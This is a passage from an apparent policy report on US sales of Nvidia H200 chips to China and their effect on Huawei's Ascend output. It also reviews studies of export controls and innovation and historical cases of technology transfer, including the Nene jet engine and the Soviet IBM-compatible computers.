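DeepSeek could have been that kind of customer. Its researchers measured the 910C at 60 percent of the performance of an H100, which has the same calculating speed as the H200. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek was still serving most of its users on Western hardware.

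DeepSeek's later work on Ascend chips has gone into running models (inference), so Huawei is learning from it about inference but much less about training. Inference is easier to move to new hardware than training because engineers can check each chip's answers against a model that already works. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI, so sales of H200s probably slow the improvement of Huawei's training software.

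### How Beijing rationed Nvidia's chips

When Washington cleared the H200 chip for sale to China in December 2025, Chinese commentators who wanted to buy it argued mostly that it would speed up China's AI work. They said Chinese companies had engineers and uses for AI but lacked computing power. A representative of a cloud company told the magazine Caixin that Chinese chips had only reached the level of the weaker H20. He dismissed the fear of lock-in because China had once imported all its computers and later made its own. An analyst at a chip design firm said much existing software would run on the H200 without changes, and cited a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Chinese chip production would not grow much until about 2027.

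Opponents worried about what would happen when the sales stopped. Companies had built systems around the H20 before Washington halted its export without warning in April 2025. Wang and Delach recount that the newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that temporarily loosening the controls could not restore trust. *People's Daily* warned that CUDA locked customers in. State media also warned that American chips might contain hidden ways to track or disable them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which the company denied.

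The commentator Hu Xijin called the H200 offer an American "strategy in plain sight" to keep China dependent and make it less eager to develop its own chips. But he accepted limited purchases if they served China's technological plans, and the government's policy ended up being similar.

Beijing stopped most purchases of the H20 in August 2025, when it told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips over security concerns. That left parts for about 700,000 H20s idle at a packaging company, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the government asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and considered tying each company's allowance to its purchases of Chinese chips. Early in 2026 it authorised the three companies to buy 400,000, but they did not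 place the orders. By July officials were reportedly telling companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should give Chinese chips priority for inference.

This compromise suits Huawei. It can make more of its 950PR inference chip without more high-bandwidth memory, so imported inference chips would compete with the product whose output it can most easily expand. Huawei's training chips are scarce and hard to use, so an H200 bought for training takes fewer sales from the company.

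ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong was the obvious place for them, but it lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for Beijing's import approval, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

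At the end of October, while the chips waited across the border, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan (about $112,000) per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. Nvidia had planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000, or 180,000 yuan, per chip, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Washington was still allowing the sales in October, so most of the difference came from Beijing's limits.

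The H200 would be a serious competitor to Huawei's 910C at the price Nvidia planned to charge. By DeepSeek's measurement, a buyer needs 1.67 of Huawei's chips to match one H200, which comes to about 183,000 yuan at 110,000 yuan each. Nvidia planned to charge almost exactly that for an H200, and a buyer choosing Huawei would also have to pay to move its software to Huawei's chips. So Huawei can sell at today's prices partly because the government keeps the H200 out.

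Nvidia's weaker cards may be a gap in Beijing's protection of Chinese chipmakers. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, which comply with American export rules, at a total list price above $35 billion. Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950PR with a related Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 6000, which suits the same stage of inference. If the cheaper 5500 suits it too, these companies have ordered four times as many competing Nvidia cards as Huawei is making 950PRs. Beijing's decision on that order could matter more to Huawei than its decision on the H200s.

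### Counting chips and counting computing power

According to IDC figures reported by The Standard (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and its market share fell to 34 percent. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, for a share of 28 percent. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia's share had been more than 60 percent a year earlier. The market grew by only about 5 percent, to 2 million chips, so Chinese makers were mostly replacing Nvidia's lost sales.

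IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted, so their total computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 each. At that rate, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 336,000 H100s. If all of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were H20s, each with about a sixth of the computing power of an H200, which matches the H100 on this measure, they would equal 113,000 H100s. If all were smuggled B300s, each about two and a half times as powerful as an H200, they would equal 1.7 million. Nvidia supplied anywhere from a third as much computing power as Huawei to five times as much.

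Very few of the chips can have been licensed H200s. Quaggin reported that the American official responsible for the licences said in July that only a trivial number had arrived. The chips were probably a mixture of H20s, weaker cards and smuggled chips. Estimates of market share depend heavily on what the analyst includes. Bernstein had forecast that Nvidia would have about 8 percent of the Chinese market in 2026 and Huawei about 50 percent, according to Park in *The Great Decoupling*.

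IDC's count allows a rough check on earlier forecasts of Huawei's output.

| Estimate of Huawei's AI chips | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | none |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese memory alone |
| McGuire, December 2025, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
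| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC's count, first half of the year only | more than 300,000 | 572,000 |

The Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 was far too low, since Huawei shipped more than 300,000 chips in the first half of that year by IDC's count. SemiAnalysis was right to put 2025 much higher, but its 2026 forecast also looks too low, because Huawei shipped about twice that many in six months. That forecast depended on Huawei running out of foreign memory, and SemiAnalysis considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading models. But Huawei had more foreign memory left than SemiAnalysis expected, and it also used slower memory.

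Forecasts of Huawei's computing power were more accurate than forecasts of its chip output. McGuire put Huawei at under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power in his middle case for 2026 and at 4 percent in his high case. Epoch AI's later estimate is just under 4 percent. Huawei made more chips than most people expected, but half of them are a cheaper kind, so the number of chips is the wrong measure of whether it is catching up.

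### Dies, memory and machines from abroad

While Beijing was rejecting Nvidia's finished chips, Chinese companies were buying foreign parts and machines to make their own chips. These purchases helped Chinese output far more than the H200 sales did.

The largest single source of Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 was Taiwan. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls, by way of a company called Sophgo. They were enough for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. On paper that is about as much computing power as 1.2 million H200s, or some 13 times what Nvidia's licensed sales in the October quarter could have supplied. Epoch AI puts the cost of the wafers at roughly $500 million. (Huawei still had to pay for memory and packaging.)

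China also stockpiled foreign memory before export controls took effect. Washington announced controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. By SemiAnalysis's count, Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in between, and Chinese companies gathered 13 million in all, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Notebookcheck reports that an engineering firm took a 910C apart and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Much of what analysts counted as Chinese production in 2025 was designed and assembled in China from foreign parts.

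Each die or memory chip can be used only once, so the direct gain lasts no longer than the chips do. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign memory in 2026. But the foreign parts also gave Huawei's engineers two years of practice in packaging large chips and working with customers while SMIC and CXMT were building up production, and Huawei keeps that experience after the stock is gone.

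Chipmaking machines last much longer than chips. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, every extra 1,000 wafers a month would let SMIC supply dies for 300,000 Ascend 950s a year, which would have as much computing power as 150,000 H200s. One Chinese company's one-time supply of 10,000 H200s is a fifteenth of that yearly amount. The comparison assumes that Huawei can get enough memory for its chips, which it often cannot. SemiAnalysis nevertheless expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

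Much of the equipment for this growth came from abroad. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. When the United States tightened its controls, Japan and the Netherlands often followed about six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT stockpiled machines in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which had not happened by September 2025.

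CXMT acquired know-how along with its machines, which fits Ma and colleagues' assumption that knowledge travels with goods. SemiAnalysis reports that CXMT hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and that American and Japanese toolmakers taught it parts of the process.

Huawei has begun to stack logic dies on top of one another, which lets it fit more transistors into a chip without better lithography. It is starting with its phone processors in 2026 and plans to first use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the dies together. Besi, the leading supplier of one type of these machines, made 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

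A shortage of customers does seem to have been the main problem for China's own toolmakers. Before the controls, they supplied 10 to 15 percent of the Chinese market despite years of state support, because chipmakers preferred better foreign machines. Their share reached 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. CSIS attributes the increase to the controls, which made Chinese factories afraid of losing their foreign suppliers. Most of the gains were probably in machines for older kinds of chip, and China's subsidies continued throughout, so the controls may not explain the whole increase. But sales of foreign tools held back Chinese toolmakers in a way that sales of Nvidia's chips did not hold back Huawei. The foreign tools also let China make more chips.

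### What the episode can show

Nobody has tried the policy that Sacks defended. Washington approved H200 sales, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November 2026. Huawei's results in 2026 therefore show how it does with little competition from the H200, and it still could not meet demand.

On rough figures, Huawei would still have sold its whole output if Beijing had let companies buy all the H200s they wanted, though probably for less money. Companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by early 2026, over twice the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei that year. Those orders plus Huawei's output would equal about 2.9 million H200s, still short of the 4 million chips that the consultant thought China's cloud companies needed, if he meant chips of that class.

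Chip sales to China were closest to unrestricted before October 2022. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia then had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market. But Washington had already barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so Nvidia's dominance does not show what Huawei could have done with a good factory and fewer competitors.

Imports can still hurt a company that sells everything it makes by lowering the price it can charge. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had entered the mainland and pushed Huawei's prices down by a fifth, Huawei would have lost about $2.4 billion of its expected $12 billion. That is a lot for a company building its own factories, but Beijing could replace it. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted observers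 who called the move to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does (*SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026). Those observers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but American sales alone are unlikely to reverse the move as long as Beijing controls both the imports and the subsidies.

Releasing the chips in Hong Kong would be a useful test. If Huawei remained sold out and kept its prices, Sacks's argument would be hard to defend while production stayed this tight. If buyers cancelled orders for Ascends, especially the 950PR, his argument would be much stronger. The result could also change within a few years. Zhao of SMIC says the industry expects a severe shortage of factory capacity in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028, and Epoch AI expects CXMT to use more than three times as many wafers for high-bandwidth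 memory at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. Once Huawei can make more chips than customers have already ordered, it will lose more from each Nvidia sale. By then the H200 will be at least four years old, and Washington would have to offer something newer to win those customers.

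## Do firms that are refused foreign technology innovate more?

Opponents of export controls often say that a ban makes the rival stronger, because firms that lose a foreign supplier start inventing for themselves. If they are right, selling chips to the rival helps it by less than the chips themselves add. Suppose 10,000 H200s would add 10 units to China's capability, and a refusal would lead Chinese firms to do extra research that adds 3. The sale then leaves China 7 units better off than a refusal would. If a refusal would reduce research instead, perhaps because firms lost foreign partners, the sale leaves China more than 10 units better off.

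Economists have tested the claim mostly with difference-in-differences studies. These studies take the change in, for example, research spending at firms affected by a policy and subtract the change over the same years at similar unaffected firms. The result is the policy's effect, provided both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

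In July 2006 the US Commerce Department proposed a new licence requirement for exports to China of 77 groups of products, including lathes, jet engines, bearings, lasers and telephone switches. Exporters would need a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put the goods to military use. After a public consultation, officials dropped 18 of the groups, and the rule took effect for the other 59 in June 2007. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese firms had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might expose them to a penalty.

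Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 dropped products and none of the 59. The two groups differ in some ways, because officials considered military value, the size of American exports and the availability of each product elsewhere when they chose what to drop. But importers of the dropped products are a much better comparison group than Chinese firms in general.

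Affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign sellers replaced only part of the lost American supply. Research spending rose by 49.1 percent, patent applications by 41.3 percent and the number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Applications in the controlled fields rose by 65.1 percent, but from such a low level that most of the additional applications were in other fields. The firms seem to have redesigned their products and processes as well as trying to replace what they could no longer buy.

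The figure for research spending is the weakest of these. Before 2007 only 32 percent of the firms reported any, and the rule raised that share by 3.6 points. The statistical method treats a firm's move from no reported spending to some as a very large increase, and such firms account for roughly two thirds of the 49.1 percent. Liu and colleagues also paired each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, growth and research history. In that comparison, the rise in research spending was too small to distinguish from zero, but the rise in patents remained. The number of applications that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose, so weak applications alone don't explain the increase.

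Patent applications in the controlled fields rose 361 percent among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, but from a low base. Before 2007 the average supplier filed about 0.02 such applications a year, or one every fifty years. The rule raised this to about 0.09, or one every eleven years. Across the 1,321 suppliers in the study, that is roughly 95 extra applications a year. The suppliers' research spending and their patents in other fields did not measurably change.

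Even that modest number may be too high. The tax records that link suppliers to customers begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues assumed that a firm's customers in 2014 were also its customers before 2007. A firm that invented a substitute in 2010 and won a new customer with it would therefore count as one of that customer's old suppliers.

Private firms drove the response, and firms that had patented before increased their patenting the most. The increase lasted at least six years, until the data end in 2013. The affected firms' sales and capital were a few percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents made the firms more productive, which matters more for the dispute over chips than the number of patents does.

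### Firms on the Entity List

Since 2018 the US government has relied much more on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American goods or technology to any organisation on the list, and officials refuse by default for most of the Chinese ones. The list includes more than a thousand Chinese organisations, including Huawei since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.

The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that blacklisting reduced innovation. It compared Chinese firms blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 with firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. The blacklisted firms' patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent when adjusted for how often later patents cited them.

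The whole decline came from firms that had previously patented with American inventors. Other blacklisted firms, if anything, filed more patents than before. Patenting fell less at firms with the largest stocks of earlier patents and in sectors where China was already close to the United States. This suggests that losing American collaborators hurt firms more than losing American goods.

Cao and colleagues also found that Chinese firms not on the list patented less if they worked in the same technical fields as the blacklisted firms or in fields that build on those technologies. Firms in the fields that supply ideas to the blacklisted firms patented slightly more, which resembles the suppliers' response after 2007.

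Several studies of companies on China's stock exchanges reach the opposite conclusion about blacklisted firms themselves. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* used data from 2017 to 2022 and found that research spending and patent applications rose. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research spending relative to firm size rose by 16.58 percent in the year after a firm was added to the list.

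Research intensity can also rise because the firm shrinks. If a company's size falls by 14 percent and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises by about 16 percent. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found signs of this in data for 2015 to 2022. Blacklisted firms' total assets fell, while their research spending did not change measurably. Government subsidies rose once, mainly for firms whose suppliers faced a presumption of refusal. Firms with a better chance of getting licences built up inventories, probably because they feared tighter rules later.

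Huawei's research spending kept growing after the US added the company to the Entity List in 2019, but more slowly than before. It rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, even though sales suffered. That is about 12 percent a year, compared with about 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, so the increase is not strong evidence that refusal spurs innovation. The studies of publicly traded companies leave out Huawei, the firm that matters most to this dispute, because it has no shares on a stock exchange.

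The financial damage was much larger than any measured change in research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that joining the list cut a firm's revenue by 58 percent, its workforce by 33 percent and its total assets by 36 percent. The loss of revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, though only firms that joined the list before 2020 had been on it that long. If a firm lost 58 percent of its revenue and kept its research budget unchanged, its research spending as a share of sales would more than double without any increase in research. The firm would also make fewer products, and so gain less from learning by doing.

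Albertson and colleagues found no effect on solvency, and infer that the list makes firms smaller without putting them out of business. The evidence that it doesn't put them out of business is weak, because the study had enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries and required at least three years of accounts after a firm joined the list. That requirement excluded any firm that closed sooner.

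Other Chinese firms may have gained what the blacklisted ones lost. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found that share prices of Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48 percent around the announcement that a customer had been blacklisted, while those of American suppliers fell by 2.93 percent. The Chinese suppliers and competitors of blacklisted firms later patented more. State-owned companies led this increase, unlike the response to the 2007 rule, which private firms had led.

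### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because some count patents while others measure their quality. *Trading Quality for Quantity* (2025) covers manufacturers listed on China's stock exchanges from 2015 to 2023. Blacklisted firms filed many more patents, but the quality of their patents fell, as measured by the share of applications approved quickly. The decline was mostly at state-owned firms and in fields that Chinese industrial policy did not favour.

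| Study | What Washington restricted | Firms studied | Years of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 product groups, if for military use | About 10,000 importers, nearly all private | 2000–2013 | Patents up 41 percent |
| Cao and colleagues | American goods and technology for named firms | Firms that patent regularly | 2006–2021 | Patents down 10 percent |
| Hayakawa and Yang | The same | Manufacturing and IT companies | 2015–2022 | Research spending unchanged, assets down |
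| *Trading Quality for Quantity* | The same | Manufacturers on the stock market | 2015–2023 | More patents of lower quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | The same | 149 firms with enough accounts | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58 percent |

The studies differ most in what the firms lost. The 2007 rule cut firms off from certain inputs but let them work with American engineers and buy everything else. A firm that has lost one input out of twenty can put its best engineers on replacing it, while a blacklisted firm may have to replace most of the twenty at once and may lose some of its engineers too.

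The firms also started from very different positions. Only 12 percent of the importers in the 2007 study had filed any patents in a typical year, so they had plenty of room to grow. Blacklisted firms already patented heavily, and Washington picked many of them because they were doing well in a sensitive field. A firm picked at its peak may slow down even without being blacklisted. Both Cao et al. and Hayakawa and Yang tried to correct for this by matching blacklisted firms with similar ones, but it is hard to find a match for a national champion.

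The timing of the data favours finding harm, because most Chinese entries on the list date from 2019 or later. Losing a supplier hurts immediately, while a new invention may take five years to reach a patent office. Cao and colleagues accept that some longer-term effects may not have appeared yet. But China was also increasing its support for chipmakers in the same years, so some of the gains in the other studies may come from subsidies that firms would have received without the blacklist.

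Chinese patents are some evidence of innovation. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) estimated the value of patents in both countries from the share prices of the companies that own them. In both countries, AI patents were worth more than other patents, although the average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one. Firms that filed only to collect subsidies would probably not produce that pattern. But patents record inventions, and much of what a chip factory needs is the ability to make the same thing millions of times with few defects. Firms don't file a patent when the share of working chips rises from 20 to 30 percent, so patent counts miss this kind of progress.

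Difference-in-differences studies also cannot measure the effect on a whole country, which is what the United States wants to know about the H200. If a blacklisted firm hires ten engineers from a firm in the comparison group, the study records a gain for one and a loss for the other, so the effect looks twice as large as the gain, even though China has no more engineers than before.

### A blockade and a shortage of rare earths

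The Napoleonic Wars provide longer-run evidence on what happens after a temporary interruption ends. From 1803 to 1815, France and its allies tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Smugglers found ways round the blockade, but the detours made British cotton yarn much more expensive in northern France, while trade routes to the south hardly changed. The north therefore got strong protection from British competition and the south got little, although no official had chosen to favour either.

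*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses this difference to test whether temporary protection has lasting effects. Regions with more protection built more mechanical spinning capacity during the blockade and still had more decades after trade resumed. An earlier version (Juhász, 2015) estimates that each additional spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about 3 additional spindles in 1840 and 5 or 6 in 1887. This corresponds to a persistence factor of about 1.04 a year up to 1840. The whole French industry was growing, but the regions with a head start grew disproportionately.

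Old equipment cannot explain the result, since a spinning machine cost a few weeks' wages and wore out in about ten years. Juhász found that firms in regions with more spinning were more productive thirty years later, which fits the idea that they learned from one another. Industrial output per person was also higher in the protected regions, but only up to the second half of the nineteenth century.

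France and Britain also put tariffs on each other's cotton goods after the wars, so some protection remained. Comparing French regions shows that the blockade moved the industry north and made it bigger there. It does not prove that France as a whole could compete with Britain without tariffs, though French cotton exports did grow considerably. According to an article by the American Economic Association, Juhász has cautioned against using the result to justify protection today, because multinational companies can now move technology and people between countries much more easily.

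China's limits on rare earth exports show the same mechanism with the roles reversed. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, electronics and catalysts, and China processes about 90 percent of the world's supply. After a territorial dispute with Japan in 2010, China tightened the limits. Prices outside China rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high until China relaxed the limits in 2015, after a World Trade Organization ruling.

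Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found a surge of patents outside China for ways to use less of the rare earths or none at all. Companies such as Toyota, Hitachi and Tesla announced similar efforts. Industries that depended heavily on rare earths also increased their exports relative to other industries in the same country. If an industry's dependence was one standard deviation above average, its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster between 2010 and 2018, or about 3 percent in total. Similar industries in China, where rare earths were plentiful, had no such gain.

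In the economic model of Alfaro and colleagues, if technology cannot change, China's limits on rare earth exports shift production of goods that use the metals there and make other countries considerably poorer. Almost all of that loss disappears once firms have had time to find ways to use less of the metals. A seller that restricts supply to hurt a rival therefore gains most in the first few years.

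### How far this carries over to advanced chips

French spinners succeeded partly because they could get the machines. Britain banned exports of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, but the French had blueprints and help from some English and Irish engineers. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, compared with 18,000 in Britain. French spinners knew how to build the machines, and the blockade then gave them a reason to build many more.

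In the comparison with chips, yarn corresponds to finished processors and spinning machines to chipmaking equipment. A ban on selling H200s to China would protect Huawei, much as the blockade protected spinners in northern France. But protection cannot quickly raise Huawei's output, because the company already sells all it can make and can't build an advanced scanner in a workshop from a blueprint. A ban on chips combined with unrestricted sales of chipmaking equipment would be most likely to build up a rival, and American policy in 2026 has been close to the reverse.

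We can learn little about scanners from the 2007 results, because the 59 product groups included instruments for testing chip wafers but no lithography machines. The estimates are also averages across all the groups, so they don't separate firms that learned to make a better lathe from firms that tried and failed to make a jet engine. Suppose that at its present pace a Chinese supplier is three years away from a good lathe and twenty years away from an advanced scanner. If a refusal raises its research by half, the lathe takes two years and the scanner about thirteen, long after an H200 bought in 2026 would have been scrapped.

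Even this example probably overstates the effect on scanners, because it assumes that 50% more research always produces 50% more progress. A scanner combines parts from many specialised firms, and a lack of experience at any one of them can delay the rest. More money also helps less when only a few hundred people abroad have the missing knowledge.

The rare-earths case is a better guide to what Chinese firms have done so far, which is to look for ways to need less of what they cannot buy. Huawei has made its dies smaller, and the laboratories have made their models more efficient. Cheap and plentiful H200s would weaken the incentive to make models more efficient in particular. Unlike SMIC, though, Toyota could still buy what it needed, at a high price, while it looked for alternatives.

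China's innovation was already becoming less dependent on the United States before the 2022 chip controls. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (June 2026), Chen and Esposito traced scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier research papers from around the world. Chinese papers accounted for 1 percent of the matches in 2000 and 26 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 percent. China overtook the United States in 2021.

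This method can overstate the influence of Chinese papers. China now publishes far more papers than it did in 2000, so a phrase is more likely to appear in a Chinese paper even if the inventor learned it from an American one. Chen and Esposito also checked which country had used each phrase first. Among phrases less than ten years old, the share China used first rose from 7 percent in 2000 to 46 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 percent. Among older phrases, the United States had used 41 percent first and China 3 percent. Chinese patents on semiconductors and AI now draw more on Chinese papers than on American ones. High-performance computing is one of three strategic fields where American papers are still slightly ahead.

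This trend makes the World Bank study's main finding less useful as a forecast. If blacklisted firms were hurt before 2020 by losing American co-inventors, firms that join the list now have less to lose. The trend also makes it hard to credit export controls with a rise in Chinese research that began two decades earlier. But Chen and Esposito measured where ideas come from, and China's main shortage in making advanced chips is of machines. The ban on the best foreign scanners stays in place whether or not the H200 is sold, so China still has that shortage and a reason to build its own scanner. As long as the ban lasts, the research that H200 sales discourage is probably worth much less to China than the computing power they provide.

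## What happened when earlier rivals were given or refused technology

Averages over thousands of firms don't show how a particular technology moved from one rival to another. Five earlier episodes give more of that detail. For each, this section describes what the rival got (a finished product, a tool or know-how), what it did with it, and how long that made a difference. It also covers what would probably have happened otherwise and what historians still dispute.

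### Britain's jet engines and the MiG-15

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy Rolls-Royce's Nene and Derwent jet engines and the right to manufacture them. The British government refused the manufacturing rights. It also withheld an export licence for the engines until that autumn, when it gave way to Soviet pressure. Rolls-Royce delivered 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents between December 1946 and January 1948, and the government banned further sales in March 1948. The junior supply minister A. R. W. Low gave this account to Parliament (Hansard, 1953).

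The British engines arrived while the Mikoyan-Gurevich bureau was designing a swept-wing fighter that drew on captured German research. The bureau's captured German engines were too weak for it. Soviet engineers put some of the British engines into prototypes, the first of which flew at the end of 1947, and took others apart to copy them. By October 1949, less than three years after the first delivery, the fighter, the MiG-15, was in service with a near-exact copy of the Nene. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* recounts that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had warned that copying might take as little as three to five years.

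Soviet factories had the engine but at first lacked the skill to make it. The historian Ilya Grinberg says in Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* that the first copies ran for only hours before failing. Much of the trouble was the metal in the turbine blades, which stretch slowly when they spin at high temperature. Soviet engineers found an alloy that withstood the heat of the Derwent but not the stretching. Building one copy of the Derwent took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947 but about 4,700 by March 1949, as workers learned by doing. Soviet engineers then developed the Nene into an engine with larger combustion chambers and about a fifth more thrust. According to Hansard (1951), British officials who examined captured MiG-15 parts confirmed that some engines were more powerful than the original.

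Low estimated that Britain led in jet engines by about five years in 1946, and by three years or less for this type of engine by 1949. He blamed the sale for about two years of the loss. This is a politician's estimate, made while his party was attacking its predecessors, but the dates roughly fit it. By 1953, British manufacturers were already abandoning engines of the Nene's type (The Spectator, 1953).

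The two-year gain in 1949 mattered because the Korean War began before it faded. MiG-15s surprised American bombers over Korea in November 1950, and a year later the B-29s had stopped flying by day. The gain would have mattered far less if the war had begun in 1955.

People have long disputed whether the sale also held the Soviets back. Its defenders argued that the Nene drew Soviet engineers away from axial engines. The Nene compressed air by flinging it outwards from a spinning wheel, whereas an axial engine passes air straight through rows of blades and so can be narrower and more efficient. Low told Parliament he could find no justification for the defenders' claim, but a secret intelligence report, *Recent Intelligence on Russian Engines*, gives it some support. The designer Mikulin had built and tested an axial engine with 6,000 pounds of thrust, against the Nene's 5,000, and the report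 suggests he dropped it when the Nene became available. But his engine had suffered many failures in flight tests, so he might have dropped it anyway, and he went on to design another with 10,000 pounds of thrust.

If there was a diversion, it did not last long. *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (Engel, 2000) recounts how American diplomats spent nearly two years from 1952 trying to stop Britain exporting its Comet airliner, because they feared that Soviet bombers would get its axial engines. On May Day 1954, new Soviet bombers flew over Red Square with axial engines that looked far more powerful than the Comet's.

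Accounts also disagree about what Britain sold. Smithsonian magazine says that Prime Minister Attlee offered to license production, but Low told Parliament that the government had classed the manufacturing rights as secret. Low's account is more credible, because he was attacking Attlee's party and had good reason to mention any licence.

### IBM's computers, copied without IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, the American range that had come to dominate the market since 1964. It called the family Ryad, Russian for "series", and brought its East European allies into the project. Soviet designers worked without IBM's help, using published manuals, internal IBM documents they had obtained, and some machines acquired despite the embargo.

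The Soviet Union made its Ryad computers compatible with IBM's System/360 mainly to use IBM's software. Earlier Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, so users wrote their own programs and could seldom share them. A compatible machine could in principle run the many programs already written for the 360. Speed was a weaker reason. According to figures in the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), the Soviet-designed BESM-6 added two numbers in 1.1 microseconds, faster than three of the Ryad models then in development.

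The programme was soon in trouble. The CIA thought Moscow had hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975 but would probably make only a few hundred. A leading Soviet academician put the cost at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, while IBM had developed the original for about $5 billion. About 300,000 people worked on the programme, more than the entire American computer industry employed. Soviet cost and labour figures are hard to compare with American ones, but copying plainly did not make the project cheap. The CIA judged that having an IBM machine to inspect helped in making a prototype but did not reduce the work of moving from the laboratory to mass production.

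In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the CIA concluded that IBM's technical information had helped the Ryad designers more than the hardware had. It estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It predicted that by the late 1980s the bloc would be about fifteen years behind, using machines like Western models of the early 1970s.

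IBM's lead over the Soviet bloc appears to have compounded, and people often blame the bloc's decision to copy IBM's computers. A country that copies IBM has to wait for each new model before it can start on its own version, and the programs it writes in the meantime tie it to IBM's design. The Soviet bloc thus became locked in to a supplier that was not selling to it, so IBM earned no revenue and Washington had no deliveries to cut off.

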